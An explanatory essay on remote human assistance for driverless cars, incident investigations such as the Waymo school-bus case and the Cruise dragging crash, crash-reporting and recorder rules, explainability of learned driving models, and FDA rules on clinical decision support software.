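Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026. Edward Markey, a US senator, had asked them about their remote staff. Their procedures differ in detail, but suppose a driverless taxi meets a lorry that is unloading across its lane. A request for help usually goes like this:

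1. The software detects that it is unsure how to proceed, and the car slows down or stops.
2. The car sends camera images and a question to an operations centre, sometimes with a proposed plan.
3. The centre's software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The driving system compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

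The last step matters because the street may have changed since the agent saw it. In *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless lorry company Aurora writes that its vehicles act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it detected a cyclist about to enter it. When Motional's agents cannot solve a problem remotely, the company may send somebody to the car.

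Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, and Tesla's can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. This avoids the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, but nobody steps in when the software is wrong with high confidence. For example, a car that mistakes a flooded street for a wet one will not request help. Level 3 takeover requests have the same weakness, although a person in the driver's seat might notice the flooding.

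### Why delay matters more in remote driving

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command takes time to travel back. If the delay is 150 milliseconds in each direction, the driver's response to a hazard reaches the car at least 300 milliseconds after the hazard appears, even if the driver reacts instantly. The table shows how far a car travels in 300 milliseconds, and in the 500 milliseconds that result from a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction.

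| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s | Distance in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

The driver's own reaction time adds to the delay. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver sees the effect of each movement late and may overcorrect. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous.

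With remote assistance, the car can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits for advice. An extra tenth of a second of delay makes little difference because the exchange already takes several seconds, most of which the remote agent probably spends looking at the scene and choosing an answer. But the scene can change before the advice arrives, so the car has to check that the advice still applies.

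Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car limits its speed to 10 mph. The low limit makes this much less risky than remote driving in ordinary traffic, but a car that moves 1.3 metres before it can respond could still hit someone nearby.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training.

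### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with the delays in the report by Markey's office, some of which come from later correspondence.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
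| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from overseas |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo's public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Not all the vehicles drive at once, though. The fleet covers about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If a car averages 20 mph while driving, about 1,200 are on the move at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. The ratio would be higher at busy times unless Waymo put more agents on duty.

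About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local driving licence and trains them in US road rules. Markey's office calls using overseas agents an unnecessary safety and security risk. It also disputes Waymo's argument that network quality matters more than distance, because the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo had already said that its two US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both claims can be true, but the difference of a tenth of a second matters little if the agents only give advice, and whether they understand the traffic rules where the cars drive matters more.

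All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Markey's office concludes that they are hiding the true level of autonomy of their vehicles. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its system, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to publishing that number alone, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey had requested and which would have addressed the objection. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these shares do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

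The rate of wrong answers would be more useful for judging safety. Waymo evidently has some record of it, since it measures agents by correctness and handling time. If agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give ten wrong answers a day. How much those errors mattered would depend on whether the questions concerned a school bus or litter on a seat.

### The school bus in Austin

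At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that fold out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, but a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

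An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

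The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office writes that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it is right about this type of question. A driving system can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, however, the car had requested information it needed to determine what was safe. Once it accepted the answer that there was no bus with active signals, driving on was consistent with its other data, so the agent did not have to tell it to pass the bus.

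The question was also too narrow. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate answers, the car could have compared each with its own camera images. If the prompt accepted only yes or no, the agent also could not answer "I can't tell" or "wait". Langer and colleagues proposed giving remote overseers a menu of possible actions, which would have made the consequence of the answer clearer.

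A better design would account for the consequences of each mistake. If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits a little longer behind an ordinary bus, but after a wrong "No" it may hit a child. The car could accept one agent's "Yes" but ask a second agent to confirm a "No", as the AI Act requires for matches in remote biometric identification. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an unclear image could mislead both.

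Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. An ordinary connection delay probably did not cause it either, because the bus was stationary and its stop arms were still out when the car passed.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after a series of similar incidents with school buses in Austin. Such an update can improve how well a car recognises a bus, but Waymo also has to decide how much an agent's answer can override. In September 2026 the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause.

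### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited longer than usual for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

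Remote assistance works with few people because cars normally need help at different times. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can give hundreds of them the same problem at once. Suppose that 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 600 cars each reach a dark signal after every minute of driving and ask for help each time, the agents will fall behind, and each car will eventually wait nearly two minutes for an answer. Keeping pace would take about 150 agents, even if no other city needed help.

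The waiting cars also make the problem worse, because they block vehicles behind them and may create new obstacles for other driverless cars. Each car might be in a safe state by itself while the fleet obstructs an ambulance.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check when drivers are less predictable. The alternative is to keep extra staff on call for rare events, which costs more and requires regular practice.

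### What UN Regulation No. 185 asks for

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted *UN Regulation No. 185*, the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of the UN's 30 July notice (United Nations, 2026).

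No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. It relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It also requires a safety management system and monitoring once vehicles are in use. Assessors therefore have to use more judgement about whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough than they do under No. 157, which sets fixed limits such as its ten-second minimum.

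The regulation covers features with and without a fallback user. If there is a fallback user, the system must establish that they are suitably engaged before it hands over control, partly by checking where they are looking. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes the mirrors, windows, windscreen and instrument display among the areas that may be relevant to driving. No. 171, by contrast, does not count looking at the dashboard as attention to the road. The broader definition makes sense for someone who has to check the mirrors and speed before taking over, but a long look at the instruments alone would show very little about whether they are engaged.

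In September 2026, four countries that had worked on the handover rules (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. They want the car to stop films and similar activities when a handover begins, reduce its control gradually, and take full control again if the person is not driving safely. If the person is not ready when the time runs out, the car should stop safely. No. 157 already contains some of these protections, which suggests that the newer rules are less explicit about them.

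Without a fallback user, the system has to reach what No. 185 calls a "mitigated risk condition", roughly the same as SAE International's minimal risk condition. A British paper lists possible reasons for doing so, including a collision, a fault, reaching the limits of where the system can drive, and a failed handover. It also raises open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess the risk, and whether the feature should stay off after the stop. The answers could determine whether a car that has stopped in a traffic lane may continue driving.

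Another difficulty arises when a passenger asks to switch the system off. The four countries and the safety council warn that the present text could seem to require the car to begin handing over whenever a user asks. They propose that a car without a fallback user should do so only if it can establish that somebody is available to drive. Otherwise a child in the back seat might become responsible for a moving car. Passengers would still need a way to ask the car to stop.

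The regulation is least clear about remote staff. The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables a feature until somebody lifts the order, according to a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats "remote intervention" as support for a system that still performs the entire driving task. This describes what Waymo's agents do, but not what Tesla's agents do when they steer.

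For the working group's October 2026 session, the United Kingdom proposed separate definitions for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggested that the group might develop requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Such requirements matter more than the definitions, given what happened in San Francisco. Until they exist, an assessor would have to find the problem in the manufacturer's safety case.

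### Rules on remote staff in the United States and Europe

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. The UN forum also worked on a companion regulation for countries, such as the United States, that do not use UN type approval. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA also plans to update its voluntary guidance and has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter. It will accept comments until July 2027, so the guidance is unlikely to help soon.

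Some companies already face narrower requirements. Zoox's letter refers to training and reporting conditions attached to a federal exemption for its vehicles, and to California's training rules for remote staff. Nuro writes that California reviews its remote assistants based in the state and adds them to the company's permits. These rules concern who the staff are and how they prepare, but would not by themselves prevent a trained, licensed agent from misreading a picture of a school bus.

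The European Union addressed remote staff earlier, in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It allows a "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes after a safe stop, or to ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The operator must not drive the vehicle. For vehicles approved under it, the regulation therefore permits most of what the American companies call remote assistance, but it prohibits remote driving of the kind Tesla uses at up to 16 km/h.

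DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), the French transport ministry's guidance on remote intervention, requires any system that relies on remote help to operate safely to include that help in its safety demonstration. If a company responded, as several did to Markey, that its vehicles are safe without help, the ministry could ask for a simulation in which a whole fleet loses its connection at rush hour, to see where the vehicles stop and whether an ambulance can get past.

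## What must an automated car be able to explain, and to whom?

The most detailed legal requirements for automated cars cover records for investigators and reports for regulators. Lawmakers have focused less on explanations for passengers, although most experiments on explanations involve passengers or drivers.

### What the recorders store

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. It typically records only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice to the British government. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not deploy them, so a car could seriously injure someone and keep no record of it.

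A second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, is meant to close that gap. It stores time-stamped flags for whether the automated system was driving, when it issued a takeover request, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a severe fault. An event such as a collision also triggers it to store more detailed data over time. If the flags show a takeover request at 14:02:10 and the driver's first steering input at 14:02:14, an investigator knows that the automated system was still driving when the car left its lane at 14:02:12.

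UN Regulation No. 185 requires such a recorder. In April 2026 the UN's group on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs gives the same interval for the companion global regulation, No. 26. The UN working party adopted revised amendments to both texts in May, before the final vote.

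Images matter because the flags come from the same software that may have failed. If the software mistakes a person for a plastic bag, its log will record a plastic bag, and only a picture lets an investigator see the mistake. In the Tempe crash, the radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a seven-second window would have covered every change in how the software classified her. But pictures alone wouldn't have revealed those changes, so investigators needed Uber's internal data.

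Some failures might never trigger a recording. For example, the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody and may not have made any emergency manoeuvre. A recorder that stores only the car's own behaviour would also miss the most important evidence in that case, which was the question the car sent and the agent's answer. A seven-second recording is too short to show how long a car had waited for help.

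Lorries pose a different problem, which is choosing what should trigger a recording. Industry groups argue in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger and that a vehicle's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. A recorder that fills up with hard-braking events may have to overwrite the record of an actual crash. When the UN group met in February 2026, it had also not decided whether the storage should survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

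### What regulators receive before and after approval

Before approval, the manufacturer explains the car to the regulator mainly through a safety case, which covers the design as a whole and not any single decision. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation.

Suppose a taxi company claims that its car will not drive on while somebody is trapped underneath. It might argue that the car stays where it is after any impact until a remote agent has checked the cameras. Its evidence could be simulations and track tests with dummies that fall at different angles. An assessor should then look for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false. In this case, the company is assuming that the car detects every impact, so it would have to show what happens when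 the car doesn't.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" once the system is in use. These reports let the authority compare the predictions in the safety case with what happened.

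The comparison is only as good as the list of events that must be reported. That list includes a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. But SAE International pointed out in April 2026, in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that the text does not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. The cars that stood waiting at dark junctions in San Francisco might therefore not have to be reported under this heading, even if one of them blocked an ambulance. The guidance that could settle such questions is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

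### Crash reports in the United States

In the United States, companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off just before impact.

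| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly in some cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved |

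The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, even if only through an unverified allegation. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order and predicts about 5,400 initial crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for level 2. There are millions of level 2 cars and only a few thousand driverless ones, but the number of reports per car is a poor guide to how often each type crashes, because the reporting criteria are stricter for driverless cars and their operators usually learn of a crash at once.

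The maker of a privately owned level 2 car may not hear of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. It was collecting data from its cars, but not for crash reports. Consumer Reports wants companies that can receive such data to be required to check it for crashes. Under the present rule, a manufacturer with poor data collection reports fewer crashes, and so looks safer, than a competitor that collects more.

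NHTSA also warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the system version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative. These fields include most of what a reader would need to understand why a crash happened.

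NHTSA defends the latest changes as removing duplicate and empty reports, and estimates that they will cut companies' annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The public loses very little when companies stop filing monthly reports with no incidents. The missing distances and confidential narratives are more serious, and the hours saved do not justify them, since an operator already knows how far its fleet has driven.

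### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but ran her over at about 19 mph (30 km/h) and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

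Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a light side impact, because a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash. The woman's legs were still visible to one of the side cameras, but the software did not recognise that a person was there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

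The pull-over was therefore a safe-stop manoeuvre that worked as designed, but the software had assessed the situation incorrectly. Under the wording that SAE International criticised, the manoeuvre might even count as successful, although the collision would still have to be reported.

Cruise had the recordings and knew within hours what had happened. It commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials, and the firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, staff showed or tried to show the full video but did not mention the dragging, which officials may have missed because of a poor internet connection. The firm blamed bad leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention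 to deceive them.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and a poor connection cannot explain that omission. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

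A better recorder would have made little difference to what officials learned in the first days. The UN's seven seconds of recording after the event would probably have covered the dragging, but a regulator can't use a recording in a company's files without knowing to ask for it. The present US order has a related weakness, because the fields that companies must update when they receive new information include the car's movement before the crash but not after it. A company would have to describe a dragging in the narrative, which it can ask to keep confidential. A plain question on the form about whether the car moved after the first impact would be much harder to overlook or evade.

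### What drivers and passengers gain from an explanation

The best-known experiment on explanations inside the car is *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015). Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before the car braked, some heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing.

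People who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Drivers preferred to hear the reason, which also led to better driving. Those who heard both messages drove most safely but had more negative feelings, perhaps because they had more to take in. The reason probably helped more than the description because drivers feel the braking a moment later anyway, whereas those who hear "Obstacle ahead" also know where to look. With a robot arm, by contrast, a worker with a hand in the way mainly needs to know what the arm will do.

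The result applies to people who share the driving with the car. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't drive, so later studies mostly measure how they feel. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza and colleagues (2024) had 39 people ride in an immersive simulator and hear either specific or vague explanations. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations as long as the car perceived the road accurately. They became more anxious when those explanations exposed the car's perception errors. Vague explanations hid the errors but did not make passengers feel safer.

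In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people in simulated drives. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. People also rated the car's driving lower, although the driving was identical. These effects were larger when the errors were more serious or the situation had more potential for harm.

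Those participants may have been reasonable. If a car announces that it is stopping for a cyclist and there is only a postbox, either its perception is faulty or the software that writes the messages is. A passenger can't tell which, and faulty perception would be a good reason to worry. That worry might be useful to a level 2 driver, because it could prompt closer supervision. But it gives a company that wants calm passengers a reason to offer fewer or vaguer explanations, which conflicts with the driver's interest. All three experiments used simulators, where nobody can be hurt, and only Koo's measured driving as well as opinions.

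### Why learned driving is harder to explain

Older driving software divides the work into stages. One detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. Investigators of the Tempe crash could examine the data passed between the stages and find that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg.

In end-to-end driving, a single neural network, trained on many hours of recorded driving, turns camera images into a path. It may never store "bicycle" or "will cross" at any step. Developers can also train it to list the objects it detects, which is useful for debugging, but the path may not depend on that list.

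Such a network can also learn the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model trained on recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light alone and ignore pedestrians. It scores well on the recordings but fails on the road, where no human driver brakes first and turns on the light. An engineer who saw a pedestrian in a recording would probably assume, wrongly, that the model braked because of the pedestrian.

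Heat maps, which researchers also use on medical images, colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. In this example, a heat map might reveal that the dashboard light influenced the network. But a heat map that highlights a cyclist does not show whether the network treated the cyclist as someone to avoid or as a sign of a narrow road.

### Testing whether the stated reason is the cause

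Another approach is to make the software write out its reasons. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 7,000 driving videos with people's descriptions of what the car did and why, and trained a model to write similar sentences. They distinguished explanations tied to the parts of the image that the driving network used from rationalisations, which only have to sound right to a person. Even the first kind has a weakness, because the model learned from onlookers who were guessing why somebody else had braked.

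Newer models write out their reasoning before producing a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that its model plans up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. Further training made the reasoning 37% more consistent with the action. But reasoning that is consistent with the action can still be a rationalisation. The text might give a cyclist as the reason for slowing down when the car was reacting to the brake lights of the van in front.

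Editing the scene, as in the earlier example of the fallen tree, can separate these possibilities:

| Scene | If the cyclist is the cause | If the van's brake lights are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist present, lights on | Slows | Slows |
| Cyclist removed, lights on | Keeps its speed | Slows |
| Cyclist present, lights off | Slows | Keeps its speed |

This test can mislead. If either cause is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, and a careless tester might conclude that neither matters. The edited picture may also look odd enough to change the model's behaviour. A second test changes the written reasoning instead of the scene. If the tester edits the text to say that the road is clear and the path stays the same, the model probably isn't using the text.

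After a crash, an investigator could use the same method, replaying the moments before it and changing one thing at a time to see what makes the car behave differently. The replay requires the exact version of the software and everything the network received, which may include radar, laser measurements and several seconds of memory. Fourteen seconds of images would let a person see what was on the road but might not be enough to rerun the decision.

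### Is measured performance enough?

Some engineers would say that explanations matter less than how often the cars crash. Human drivers often cannot explain a swerve either, and their later accounts may be self-serving. A car that kills fewer people is safer even if nobody understands it, and a regulator might approve a less safe car because its explanations are fluent.

Large fleets are making this argument more practical. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so this would take it a little over a year. But the company will have updated its software many times by then, and city driving is not directly comparable with the national average, which includes motorways and country roads.

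US policy is moving towards measuring how automated vehicles perform. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The following month it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Such standards would require mileage figures, which the crash-reporting order does not collect.

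Crash rates are the better evidence on whether a fleet should be on the road at all, but they are much weaker evidence on rare failures. Pedestrians are so rarely trapped under driverless cars that Cruise's overall crash rate would hardly have reflected the failure, yet all 950 cars ran the same software. One well-investigated case was enough to identify the fault and recall the cars. That explanation came from recordings and engineering analysis and did not depend on the car describing its own reasons. Until written reasons regularly pass tests like the one with the cyclist, regulators have more to gain from complete recordings and the means to rerun them than from text on a passenger's screen.

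## When must a clinician be able to check the software's reasoning?

A clinician usually has more time to read an explanation than a driver or a worker beside a robot arm, and US law relies on this. Software does not count as a medical device if it lets a doctor or nurse check the basis of its recommendations and meets three other criteria. The developer can then sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

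Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The software must meet all four criteria:

- Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
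- Recommendation: it supports a healthcare professional, or makes recommendations to them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Review: its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Nurses and pharmacists count as professionals here. Software that advises patients or their families cannot qualify, however well it explains itself.

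The developer judges for itself whether its product qualifies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation of the criteria. The review criterion depends on what the software is for rather than how clinicians use it, so a product could meet it even if no doctor ever opened the explanation. FDA says developers may need usability tests "in some cases".

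### What the clinician should be able to see

Suppose a program suggests antibiotics for urinary infections. To meet the review criterion, FDA recommends that the program or its documentation provide the following.

- Its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for, such as adults who are not pregnant.
- The inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good the data must be.
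- A plain-language account of how the developer built it, including the general approach (a guideline, a statistical model or machine learning, say) and the data. A doctor should be able to tell whether the patients in those data resemble their own.
- The results of validation studies and the limits they revealed, such as groups of patients in whom the developer never tested it.
- The facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, and any values that are missing or unexpected.

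Most of this information describes the product. Only the facts about the patient explain a single output, and a doctor would probably use those most at the bedside. The FDA also advises developers to show the most relevant details first to avoid information overload.

In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and doctors have time to think about its advice. But the developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced a recommendation. The software therefore fails the criterion, and FDA treats it as a device. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can meet the criterion if it names the practice guideline, shows how the patient's details match it and reports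 missing data.

A complex learned model can also qualify, because FDA does not insist on a model simple enough to read directly. The developer is supposed to show the key variables behind a recommendation, but FDA does not recommend testing whether those variables produced it, as researchers do for driving models by using edited scenes. A doctor might therefore carefully review a plausible list of reasons that had little to do with the output.

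### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance replaced FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Law firms disagree about how much changed. DLA Piper (2026) sees a "notable departure", while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Comparing the 2022 and 2026 guidance shows that the amount of change depends on the product.

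| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a particular disease | Counts as a specific output, so it fails the recommendation criterion | FDA removed this statement, and some longer-term scores now escape enforcement |
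| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and the review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
| Automation bias | A reason to reject single outputs and urgent uses, mainly under the recommendation criterion | Discussed under the review criterion, with emphasis on urgency |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

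FDA has substantially changed its position on single recommendations. In 2022 it warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. In its 2026 guidance, FDA still discusses automation bias but drops that warning without explaining why the concern was wrong.

There is still a reasonable case for the change. Under the old guidance, a developer whose software had found the one suitable drug could avoid regulation by adding two worse ones to the list, which would not help the doctor or the patient. But the developer will be the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate. If the software overlooks a good alternative, the doctor sees a single answer presented as the only appropriate one, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. The relief is also less secure than the statutory exemption, because these products are still devices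 in law and FDA could resume enforcement by changing its guidance, without a vote in Congress.

Very little changed for urgent software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says FDA moved its objection to urgent uses from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, but kept the same overall approach. The approach is indeed the same, but FDA had already excluded urgent tasks under the review criterion in 2022, reasoning that a clinician would probably lack the time to check. The 2026 move was of the discussion of automation bias. An article in the National Law Review pointed out that FDA had left the old wording about urgent decisions under the recommendation criterion in at least one place. The correction of 29 January removed such a reference.

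Covington also notes that FDA still has not defined "time-critical". In FDA's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, while a score for the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can escape enforcement. A developer whose software predicts complications over the next week has to guess whether FDA will consider it time-critical. FDA also applies the term to software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure, so it covers more than bedside emergencies.

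The FDA's new wording on algorithms has attracted less attention but matters more for whether a clinician can check the software. In 2022 the FDA wanted developers to summarise the logic or methods behind a recommendation. It now accepts a general description at a level of detail that suits the user. This may spare doctors pages of statistics, but a developer could use it to justify a description as vague as "a machine-learning model trained on hospital records".

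### Two examples

The antibiotic program reads a patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics from the record and suggests nitrofurantoin. It shows the guideline and its date, notes that the patient is allergic to penicillin and warns that there is no recent kidney test. Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for people with poor kidney function, so the warning gives the doctor a reason to order the test or choose another drug.

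FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices.

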